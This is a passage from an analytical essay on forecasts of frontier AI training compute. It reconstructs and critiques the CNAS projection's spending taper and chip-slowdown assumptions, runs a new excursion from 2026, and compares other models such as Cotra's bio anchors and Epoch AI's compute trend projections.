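1. Spending: $8 trillion ÷ $30 billion ≈ 270.
2. Chips: 102 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 6.
3. Together: 270 × 6 ≈ 1,600, which matches the gap apart from rounding.

So the taper accounts for a factor of about 270 and the chip slowdown for a factor of about 6. In orders of magnitude, these are 2.4 and 0.8, so slower chips cause about a quarter of the shortfall. It doesn't matter which change is calculated first, because the factors multiply.

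Chips contribute more to the gap over time. They contribute nothing in 2027, when the taper has already cut compute to a third of the baseline. In 2030, spending accounts for a factor of 11 and chips for a factor of 1.35. In 2033, the factors are about 50 and 2.4. If chips were still not improving by 2042, where Scharre's charts end, their factor would be 44.

Scharre's tables don't include the two runs with only one change each. Multiplying the same components in other combinations gives those runs. The dates in the last column also come from this reconstruction.

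| Spending | Chips | Compute in 2036, relative to GPT-4 | Reaches 10,000 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 17 million | Late 2029 |
| Baseline | Slowdown | 2.7 million | Start of 2030 |
| Taper | Baseline | 60,000 | Early 2033 |
| Taper | Slowdown | 10,000 | 2036 |

Slower chips delay a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by about three years with tapered spending, but by about three months with baseline spending. The delay is shorter with baseline spending partly because the model arrives around 2030, before the slower chips have fallen far behind, and partly because a developer whose budget more than doubles every year can make up for worse chips much faster than one whose budget grows by a third each year.

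Any estimate that a chip slowdown would cause a three-year delay therefore depends on how fast spending is growing at the time, whereas the sixfold loss by 2036 depends only on the chips.

Chip improvement matters considerably, even though the spending taper cuts compute by a factor of 270 and slower chips cut it only sixfold. The factor of 270 comes from comparing $30 billion with $8 trillion, and nobody expects a company to spend $8 trillion on one training run, so most of the compute removed by the taper was never going to exist. Once spending is limited to what a company could pay, the sixfold loss from chips is a large part of the remaining uncertainty. To make up for it in 2036, a developer would have to spend about $180 billion instead of $30 billion.

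### How much depends on the taper

The extra 1.5 months a year has no empirical basis, and Scharre says it is arbitrary. An appendix gives the costs for three other tapers. Combining each of these with the two chip paths gives the following 2036 compute levels, which are again a reconstruction.

| Months added to the cost doubling time each year | Cost in 2036 | Compute with slower chips, relative to GPT-4 | Compute with chips on trend, relative to GPT-4 |
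|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 trillion | 2.7 million | 17 million |
| 0.5 | $400 billion | 140,000 | 860,000 |
| 1.0 | $80 billion | 28,000 | 170,000 |
| 1.5 | $30 billion | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 2.5 | $8 billion | 2,700 | 16,000 |

Going from the mildest taper to the strongest changes compute by a factor of about 50, while the chip slowdown changes it by a factor of 6. Assuming an extra 1.0 month a year instead of 1.5 gives almost three times as much compute from the same chips, and there is no particular reason not to assume 1.0.

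The choice of historical trend matters just as much. Cottier estimated in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that the cost of training large models grew by 0.2 OOMs a year. At that rate, with no taper, the cost of a training run would rise from $50 million in 2022 to about $32 billion in 2036, which is almost exactly Scharre's figure with the taper. The taper's effect by 2036 is therefore about as large as the effect of choosing one estimate of past cost growth over the other.

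The taper also begins much too early to fit its rationale. Scharre introduced it because growth should slow as costs near the limit of what companies can afford, but the doubling time starts to lengthen in 2022, when a run costs $50 million. By 2027, a run costs $1.2 billion with the taper and $3.6 billion without it. A company that can spend tens of billions could easily afford either.

Suppose instead that costs follow the baseline until they reach $20 billion in 2029, then stay flat. With the same chip slowdown, compute would be about 3,500 times GPT-4's in 2029, seven times the roughly 500 in Scharre's constrained case. By 2036 it would be about 6,700 times GPT-4's, somewhat below Scharre's 10,000. A sudden stop in spending growth is not very realistic either, but the two paths differ much less in 2036 than in 2029. So if companies are as willing to spend as Scharre supposed, the constrained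 figures for the late 2020s are more likely to be too low than the figure for 2036.

A taper can also be derived from lead times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger clusters take longer to prepare, and guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 on current trends. The one-year figure is a guess too, but other people can check it against how long real projects take. It couldn't simply replace Scharre's taper, though, because it applies to all the compute a company owns, and a company can for a while put a growing share of that into its largest training run.

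### Cost of a run and cost of a cluster

Scharre compares the cost of a training run with companies' capital expenditure, which makes large runs look more affordable than they are. The cost of a run covers the use of the chips during training, but the developer or its cloud provider has to buy the whole cluster first. According to leaked details that Scharre cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs. At $50 million, the run cost $2,000 per GPU, far less than the price of buying one.

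The same will be true of a $20 billion run. If the run takes 100 days and the chips last three years, the cluster costs roughly 11 times as much as the run, or more than $200 billion. The developer can use the cluster for other work before and after, so the run's share of the cost may still be $20 billion. But somebody has to raise the money for the whole cluster up front, and on this reading private finance would start to reach its limits at a lower cost per run than Scharre assumed.

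Companies might also be able to pay more than Scharre assumed. Scharre mentions that costs could go past tens of billions of dollars if governments funded training runs or AI earned enough to pay for them. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that government spending of $244 billion a year for three years would allow a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That's nearly 6,000 times GPT-4's compute, a level the constrained case reaches only in about 2034.

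### Spending that ignores chip prices

The two changes in the constrained case are independent. Developers follow the same spending path whether chips improve by 39 percent a year or not at all, which seems implausible.

Companies might spend more if chips do not improve. A company that decides it needs a model ten times larger than its last one to keep up with competitors would have to pay ten times as much. The slowdown would then mainly raise costs, and compute would fall by less than a factor of six.

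They might also spend less, because some runs will no longer seem worth doing if $30 billion buys only a sixth of the compute it would have bought with better chips. Over a longer period, weaker chip sales would leave the industry less money for research, which would slow progress further. Either effect would make compute fall by more than a factor of six.

Longer replacement cycles would work in developers' favour, but Scharre's path for computation per dollar leaves them out, since it follows price-performance alone.

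It isn't obvious which of these effects would be larger. Fixing the spending path is a fair simplification for an illustration, and it allows the arithmetic to be broken into its separate factors, as above. But it also means that the sixfold loss is the effect slower chips would have if nobody reacted to them.

### Dates from a model of speed

Scharre took dates from Epoch AI's forecast of GPU speed and applied them to price-performance. Epoch AI's team had originally wanted to forecast price-performance themselves, but they found future prices too hard to estimate, as they explained when answering readers' questions about the model.

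Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* offers a possible defence of forecasting chip speed, but that defence doesn't suit Scharre's projection. The argument is that if the big AI companies are short of time rather than money, their training compute should grow with the speed and number of cores of the chips they can get, whatever those chips cost. In Scharre's projection, money is the constraint, and the taper is meant to keep costs within what companies can pay.

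The complete stop is also more pessimistic than the modellers expected. In the same exchange, one of them expected progress to "just slow down a bit" in the next decade rather than stop entirely, because chip designers would change or replace today's type of GPU once transistors stopped shrinking. Scharre's excursion applies the model's result to all price-performance improvement, including the gains from specialised circuits, number formats and lower profit margins, which the model leaves out.

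The exact date matters, but less than the spending taper does. The table below keeps Scharre's tapered spending but replaces the gradual slowdown with an abrupt stop at the start of different years.

| Chips stop improving in | Chip gain from 2022 to 2036 | Compute in 2036, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.2 | 3,100 |
| 2031 | 19.5 | 12,000 |
| 2033 | 38 | 22,000 |
| 2035 | 73 | 43,000 |
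| After 2036 | 102 | 60,000 |

Epoch AI's median date for the end of all growth in GPU speed was 2033, not 2031. Using 2033 would roughly double Scharre's figure for 2036. If growth stopped in 2027, the figure would fall to less than a third of its value.

### An illustration and its use

Scharre offers the chip scenario only as an illustration because the range of possible outcomes is wide. Chips could hit hard limits within a few years of 2024 or keep improving for another 20 years or more, and Scharre saw no good basis for choosing between these. The spending taper is also only an illustration of what slower growth would look like, because the uncertainties about spending are "massive."

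That is a sensible reason for not attaching a probability, but without one, readers can't combine the baseline and the constrained case into an expected level of compute, or judge how much weight to give the 10,000-fold figure for 2036. Scharre also didn't run an excursion with faster chip progress, although the study mentions AI-designed chips and new kinds of computer as possibilities. As a result, the baseline wrongly looks like an upper bound for chips.

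The executive summary is worded less carefully than the body of the study. The constrained projection is the main line in its charts, and the text describes a thousandfold increase as possible within "anticipated cost and hardware constraints", although the study contains no forecast that those particular constraints will occur. The 95 percent confidence band on the compute chart can't cover the chance that the arbitrary taper or the date of the chip slowdown is wrong.

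This does little to weaken the thousandfold claim, because many combinations of spending and chips reach that level by the early 2030s. Even with the strongest taper and the chip slowdown together, compute would reach it in about 2032. The figures for the mid-2030s depend much more on the assumptions. In 2036, the reconstructed runs range from 2,700 to 17 million times GPT-4's compute. Even without the $8 trillion budgets, the highest is about 300 times the lowest.

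## What would a slowdown starting now do to frontier compute?

Enough time has passed to compare Scharre's projection with events and then run a new excursion from developers' position at the end of 2026.

### The largest runs and the CNAS projection

The largest training run in public data is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it already held the record that September, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

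Developers have probably trained larger models since without reporting it, as they publish few details of their training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest run would now be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the largest run can shrink while budgets rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

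Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100 and 40 percent utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 240 times GPT-4's training compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to handle over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

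Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the models developers trained on about 100,000 H100s in 2024, such as Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, possibly used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. The CNAS figures for 2025 and 2026 below come from the formulas behind the two projections.

| Year | CNAS baseline | CNAS constrained | Largest run, or capacity for one |
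|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's estimate for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | 7.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ (capacity of Colossus 2 over 100 days) |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ (expected capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin over 100 days) |

Scharre's projection has held up well so far. Grok 4 is within 10 percent of the constrained figure for 2025, and the 2024 estimate is a little above both figures. The last two rows are upper limits, because a developer seldom gives a whole site to one run for 100 days. Still, developers with hardware on that scale could match the baseline if they wanted to. These comparisons don't test the chip slowdown, which doesn't start until 2027.

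### Capital spending and the cost of a run

Scharre used Meta's 2022 capital expenditure of $32 billion as one benchmark for a spending limit of tens of billions of dollars a year. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that's up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. The top of Meta's range is about 4.5 times what it spent in 2022, when Scharre's projection begins.

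These sums pay for land, buildings, power equipment and chips, and most of the chips will do something other than train a frontier model. An AI developer's own budget is a closer measure. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, and the other half served users. If the split is similar this year, research and training take about $25 billion, which is already in Scharre's range. But in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, so the final run for any one model costs much less. (OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware, so adding their budgets to the cloud companies' capital spending would count many chips twice.)

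By Nesov's numbers, a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026 and to cost $22 billion to $28 billion, including buildings and networking. A training run of three and a half months there would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the hardware lasts three years, the run takes up about a tenth of its life, so the run's share of the cost is roughly $2.4 billion. Scharre's baseline gives $2.2 billion for a run of that size, so Scharre's forecast of computation per dollar has been about right.

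### A new excursion

This scenario assumes that compute for the largest runs has been growing 4.5-fold a year, between the 4.4-fold that Epoch AI reports for AI models since 2010 and the 5-fold for frontier language models since 2020. Chip price-performance grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing 4.5 by 1.49 leaves 3.02-fold annual growth from everything else, mostly increased spending.

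Chip progress then either continues at the same rate, slows to half that rate or stops. At half the rate, measured in logarithms, price-performance improves 1.22-fold a year (the square root of 1.49) and doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 1.7.

Spending follows one of four paths: it keeps growing 3.02-fold a year, grows at that rate for two years and then levels off, levels off immediately, or grows at the pace of the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and dividing by 1.49 gives spending growth of 1.68-fold a year. That looks reasonable, since the four companies' capital spending rose about 1.8-fold this year.

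The middle columns give training compute after five years as a multiple of today's.

| Spending on the largest run | Chips on trend | Chip gains halve | Chip gains stop | Chips' share of growth on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.02-fold a year | 1,850 | 680 | 250 | 27% |
| Grows 1.68-fold a year | 98 | 36 | 13 | 44% |
| Grows 3.02-fold for two years, then flat | 67 | 25 | 9 | 47% |
| Flat | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1 | 100% |

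Stopping chip progress reduces compute after five years by a factor of 7.3 in every row, but the loss matters much more in the lower rows. While spending triples each year, chips provide about a quarter of the growth, and a developer without better chips reaches the 1,850-fold level 22 months late. With flat spending, chips provide all of the growth, so halving their progress doubles the wait for a 7.3-fold gain from five years to ten, and stopping it ends growth.

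The spending growth in the top row can't last for five years. If a run costs $2.4 billion today, 250-fold growth would take it to $600 billion, and the cluster would cost about ten times that. Two more years of tripling are just about conceivable, since they would lead to a $22 billion run on a cluster costing around $230 billion, slightly more than Amazon's capital spending this year. So the realistic rows for the early 2030s are those in which chips provide at least 44 percent of the growth.

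Assuming different starting growth rates changes the totals more than the pattern. With 5-fold compute growth, the chips' share in the top row is 25 percent instead of 27. If chip improvement stops completely, the five-year loss ranges from 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold across the 90 percent interval for the chip trend.

### The case that slower chips would matter little

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review organised by the British government, accepted that limits on transistor size and energy efficiency might slow GPU progress this decade. It concluded that this "would have only a limited impact on scaling", because developers had raised compute mainly by buying more GPUs.

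That is the top row of the table, and it fairly describes the years up to 2024, though the review probably understates the chips' contribution. It estimates that price-performance grew roughly 30 percent a year, which would account for 19 percent of the fourfold yearly growth in compute. It separately mentions a further 10- to 100-fold gain from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Spread over the 14 years from 2010, that gain would raise the chips' share to between 31 and 43 percent.

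The argument also fails once companies can no longer buy many more GPUs each year. According to the same review, large technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times, after which funding would be harder to find. At fourfold growth a year, that takes three to five years, so the argument holds until some time between 2027 and 2029.

Later editions keep the diagnosis but put more emphasis on investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) again names spending on more chips, ahead of better chips, as the main driver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that the industry can overcome the difficulties in making and improving chips at least until 2030, "if investment is sustained". It cites an estimate that chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, while current growth would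 require only 10,000 times. If chips stopped improving entirely from now until the end of 2030, compute would be lower by a factor of about 5, which is within that tenfold margin. Making up the difference would require buying about five times as many chips, and the 2026 edition treats future investment as a major unknown.

### Fixed budgets and fixed compute

Like Scharre's, the new excursion uses fixed-budget reasoning, in which developers spend the same amount regardless of how much chips improve. In fixed-compute reasoning, developers instead decide how large a model they need and pay what it costs.

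Economists would describe the range between these cases with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If computation costs *p* times as much as it would have on the old trend, then:

compute falls by a factor of *p*^*e*

spending rises by a factor of *p*^(1 − *e*)

After five years without chip progress, *p* is 7.3.

| Elasticity | Spending compared with trend | Compute compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
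| 0 (fixed compute) | 7.3 times higher | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times higher | 2.7 times lower |
| 1 (fixed budget) | Unchanged | 7.3 times lower |
| 1.5 | 2.7 times lower | 20 times lower |

It's hard to work out *e* from the past, because budgets rose for reasons that had little to do with chip prices, such as the success of ChatGPT. I suspect it's low now and will rise. A developer racing its competitors can find the extra money for a $2 billion run but probably not for a $20 billion one, and investors may decide that a model costing several times more than planned isn't worth training.

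Without better chips, developers can keep compute growing 4.5-fold a year only by raising spending 4.5-fold a year. The cost of a training run would then rise from $2.4 billion to $20 billion in 1.4 years instead of 1.9. This would delay the loss of compute, but developers would reach their financial limit sooner.

### Older chips and electricity

A company's total compute can keep growing after its annual purchases level off, because the new chips add more compute than the retiring ones remove. Suppose a company has bought 4.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before and retires chips after three years. Its fleet now equals 1 + 1/4.5 + 1/20 = 1.27 times this year's purchases. If it keeps buying the same chips in the same quantity every year, then after two years its fleet equals three times this year's purchases, or 2.4 times today's fleet.

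If the company also keeps its chips for six years instead of three, the fleet reaches 4.7 times today's size after five years. If chips had kept improving on trend, with flat spending and three-year replacement, the fleet would have grown 12-fold, so a complete stop leaves it smaller by a factor of 2.6 instead of 7.3.

This helps a company's total compute more than it helps its largest run. Developers usually train on one cluster of similar chips, and spreading a run over several sites of different ages is awkward. Some chips will also fail within six years.

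The bigger fleet also needs more electricity. OpenAI reported using about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in that time, so compute per gigawatt rose by a factor of roughly 1.8. Without that improvement, OpenAI would have needed about 3.4 gigawatts. At the same pace, five years of efficiency gains would multiply compute per gigawatt by about 4.3, and a developer that lost those gains would need new power supplies to make up the difference.

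The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that American power projects can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. If chips stop becoming more energy-efficient, those runs are more likely to need power near the top of that range, and power could limit compute before money does. A slowdown in price-performance alone, for example because TSMC or NVIDIA raised prices, would not have this effect.

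### Longer training runs

Developers have also raised compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the speed of each chip has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in compute, longer training for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter.

The gain from training time will run out. A developer aiming for a fixed release date has to decide when to start. If it starts earlier it gets more days of computing, but it commits itself to older chips and older methods. With technology improving at a continuous rate *g*, the useful result of a run of length *L* is proportional to:

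*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year. On that trend, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

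If chips stop improving, there is no reason to wait for better ones. The hardware term drops out of *g*, which falls to 1.10, and the best run length becomes 10.9 months. Runs could then be 27 percent longer, which would make up for about seven months of lost chip progress at the 49 percent rate.

The biggest training runs may have more room to grow than the trend suggests, because they could last longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from a run length of 100 days, based on GPT-4 and Grok 3, which were trained about two years apart. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months on the same cluster would multiply its compute by 2.7, as much as two and a half years of chip progress. The developer would have to release its model later and give up other uses of the cluster during the extra months.

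When training runs stop getting longer, annual growth in compute loses a factor of 1.4 and falls from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold. Chips then account for 34 percent of the growth, up from 27 percent.

### Lead times and the supply of chips

Lead times, as well as money, can limit how quickly companies add compute. Epoch AI lists the delays at each scale. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At around $300 billion, existing chip factories no longer suffice, and building a new one takes four to five years. Investors are unlikely to fund several of these steps at once, so they wait to see what the last one earned.

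To make up with money for the factor of 7.3 lost to slower chip improvement, a developer would have to build on a scale 0.87 orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in scale takes an extra year, though it also considers four months plausible. The added delay would therefore be between 3 and 10 months, on top of the cost.

Spending hasn't followed this prediction so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the prediction in 2025, and the company's 2026 compute budget is roughly triple its 2025 one. But Epoch AI also expected that training compute could keep growing 5-fold for another year or two while companies shifted more of their chips to training, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

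Lead times also delay the effects of a chip slowdown. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and developers have already planned their 2027 training sites around chips that NVIDIA and others have designed. If chip designs stopped improving tomorrow, there would be little effect on frontier training runs before 2028.

The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI's computing power has about quadrupled each year, while the industry's chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, so OpenAI must be taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production, where investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. This could put them in the second row of the excursion table, where chips provide 44 percent of the growth, even if investment doesn't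 fall.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov worked out what happens when funding stops growing while chips keep improving. The calculation compares the speed of whole training systems:

1. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s and a speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The Abilene system was to reach 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026. That is growth of about 3.55-fold a year.
2. An H100 system of 2024 cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A Blackwell system costs about $55,000 for 2.5 times as much, so price-performance improved 1.42-fold a year.
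3. The cost of the largest system grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace it reaches $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible and $770 billion was out of reach unless AI had become a huge commercial success by then. When funding levels off, growth in training compute drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Training compute rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then takes another 22 years, until 2050, to rise by the same factor again.

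The estimate agrees well with the excursion. It leaves out training time, but multiplying 3.55 by Epoch AI's 1.4-fold growth in training time gives almost exactly the 5-fold trend. The dates may be slightly early, because Nesov wrote when the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion of capital spending a year, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each now plan to spend more than $140 billion in 2026. But $770 billion is still more than all four companies' plans combined. Because costs more than double every year, a company that can afford 2.35 times as much as Nesov assumed gets only one more year of fast growth.

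One objection in the comments was that NVIDIA's profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing so fast, making data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent cut would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8. If the cut came before 2029, it would make the later slowdown look even sharper. Nesov later estimated NVIDIA's margin at about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so removing it would save less than a year.

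Another reader preferred to start from factories instead of budgets:

training compute = speed per mm² of chip × mm² produced × share used for the run × training time

For the next few years, this reader expected yearly growth of 1.35-fold in speed per area, 1.65-fold in production and 1.5-fold in the share, or about 3.3-fold in total. Once the share stops growing, total growth falls to 1.56-fold a year, with 1.2-fold from chips and 1.3-fold from production. Nesov reached almost the same figure from budgets. The largest companies' capital spending is three to four times the inflation-adjusted cost of the dot-com boom's largest projects, so Nesov allowed budgets to grow about 1.1-fold a year, which gives 1.55-fold if chips keep improving on trend. The second 2,000-fold increase then arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. I find this budget growth more believable than flat funding, since the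 largest companies will probably keep getting richer.

The most serious objection is that the 1.4-fold rate may not hold. A commenter argued that if chip sales levelled off, so would the research they pay for, and improvement might fall "to near zero" just when frontier compute depended on it most. Nesov answered that delayed results from the present boom could sustain progress through the 2030s, but accepted that the slowdown would be worse if they didn't. If chip gains only halved and funding stayed flat, frontier compute would grow 1.18-fold a year and take 45 years to grow another 2,000-fold.

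## How do other compute forecasts model slower chip progress?

Scharre's taper is one of several ways to model a slowdown in chip progress. Other forecasters have used a ceiling that chips reach late in the century, a slower rate of improvement, or a return to an older trend. Some have made no adjustment to chip progress and looked at bottlenecks that matter sooner. The choice hardly affects forecasts of compute in 2030 but can change those for 2040 by a factor of 20.

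### A ceiling decades away

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cotra guessed the compute required from quantities in biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, so people call the model "bio anchors". The rest of the model forecasts compute from hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

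As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after a gain of about six orders of magnitude. The curve is logistic, meaning that it grows exponentially at first and flattens near a maximum. A standard curve of this kind has the form:

FLOP per dollar after *t* years = *M* ÷ (1 + (*M*/*P* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/2.5))

*P* is the starting value and *M* the maximum. Cotra's 2020 inputs were 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and a maximum of 10²⁴. With those numbers, a dollar buys 4 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025, and 64 times as much in 2040. The maximum is still about 40,000 times higher than the 2040 value, so it has had no visible effect by then. If growth never slowed, chips would reach the maximum around 2078. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* likewise finds that computing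 costs in the model stop falling after about 50 years.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040, which implies about $5 billion in 2030. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030 and 2.6 × 10³⁰ in 2040.

The starting value affects those results far more than the ceiling. In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) lists the reasons. NVIDIA's A100 was two to three times better per dollar than the older chip Cotra had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were keeping chips busier. The revision multiplies every later compute figure by 9.5, which is equivalent to eight years of progress at Cotra's own rate.

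CNAS gives the ceiling of 10²⁴ in FLOP/s per dollar, but Cotra's figure is in FLOP per dollar. A chip that runs for three years at 40 percent of its top speed does as much work as it would in 3.8 × 10⁷ seconds at full speed. The ceiling is therefore about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per dollar, and reading 10²⁴ as a speed makes it 38 million times too high. At a 2.5-year doubling time, chips would take 63 years to improve from the correct ceiling to the mistaken one.

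Cotra did not assume that transistors would keep improving as they had. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises how computation could become 144 times cheaper in about 20 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including shorter number formats | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years when designs change slowly | 2 |
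| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Economies of scale and closer optimisation | 2 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate in the model. Transistors contribute only a factor of 3. The last three rows contribute a combined factor of 8, and those gains would come because technical progress had slowed and chip designs had stabilized. This is a good argument against Scharre's assumption that price-performance stops improving in the same year as chip speed, although the factor for deep-learning chips overlaps with gains that NVIDIA has already delivered.

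Cotra trusted the hardware forecast only until about 2040 and considered it the part of the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar have been close so far, but that the forecast of algorithmic progress was badly wrong.

### A slower rate

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn wrote that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware progress. Hobbhahn reran the model with a best-guess doubling time of 2.8 years and gave 3 years as a personal view. At 2.8 years, chips improve 41-fold between 2025 and 2040 instead of 64-fold, which cuts compute in 2040 by about a third if spending stays the same.

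Each of these is a single rate for the whole period. Hobbhahn criticised the model for this, arguing that doubling times should be "distributions that change over time". The simplest fix is to change the rate once. If price-performance doubled every 2.8 years until 2030 and every 3.5 years afterwards, it would improve 25-fold by 2040. The forecaster has to choose a date and a second rate but doesn't have to know the physical limit, which helps because estimates of the limit differ by orders of magnitude.

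Hobbhahn withdrew the objection in December 2023. The forecast of a slowdown came largely from measuring speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers had stopped using. With tensor cores and shorter number formats included, hardware had improved faster than Moore's law.

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) forecast a much slower fall in the price of computation. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years. At that rate, chips improve about 13-fold between 2025 and 2040. When the Institute put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending caused more of that delay than chip prices did.

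The forecasters gave sensible reasons for expecting slower progress, including physical limits and the risk of a war over Taiwan, but their data were poor. On one team, five of eight members started from out-of-date prices and so predicted that future chips would be worse value than chips already on sale. The 4.1-year figure comes from comparing two predicted prices, so an error in the earlier one changes the rate. The forecasters underestimated the chips of 2024, so progress from that year's real prices to their predicted 2050 price would be even slower than the 4.1-year figure implies. The forecasting question also left out gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which Cotra had counted.

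### A return to an older trend

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla took a different approach in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022). They projected training compute directly, without separate forecasts of chips and spending. Compute had doubled about every 6 months since 2010 and about every 20 months before that, roughly in line with Moore's law. They assumed that the fast trend would give way to the slow one:

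growth rate = *F*^*w* × *S*^(1 − *w*), with *w* = exp(−*t*² ÷ 2*R*²)

*F* is the fast rate, *S* the slow rate, *t* the number of years since 2022 and *R* the number of years until the "reversion date". The weight *w* starts at 1 and falls towards 0. (The text says that it equals one half at the reversion date, but this formula gives 0.61 there and reaches one half about 18 percent later.)

Chips affect the forecast through *R*. Budgets can't outgrow the economy for long, and the faster computation gets cheaper, the longer developers can keep up the 6-month doubling. The researchers considered three cases, and the second column below converts their figures into doubling times.

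| Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Doubling time of computation per dollar | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 3.6 years | 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | 2.1 years | 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 18 years | 5% |

The 12-year figure includes 3 extra years from specialised hardware, and the 18-year figure includes 6. Most measurements of AI chips are much closer to the 2.1-year case than to the case given three-quarters of the weight, so by the researchers' logic fast growth could last until about 2034.

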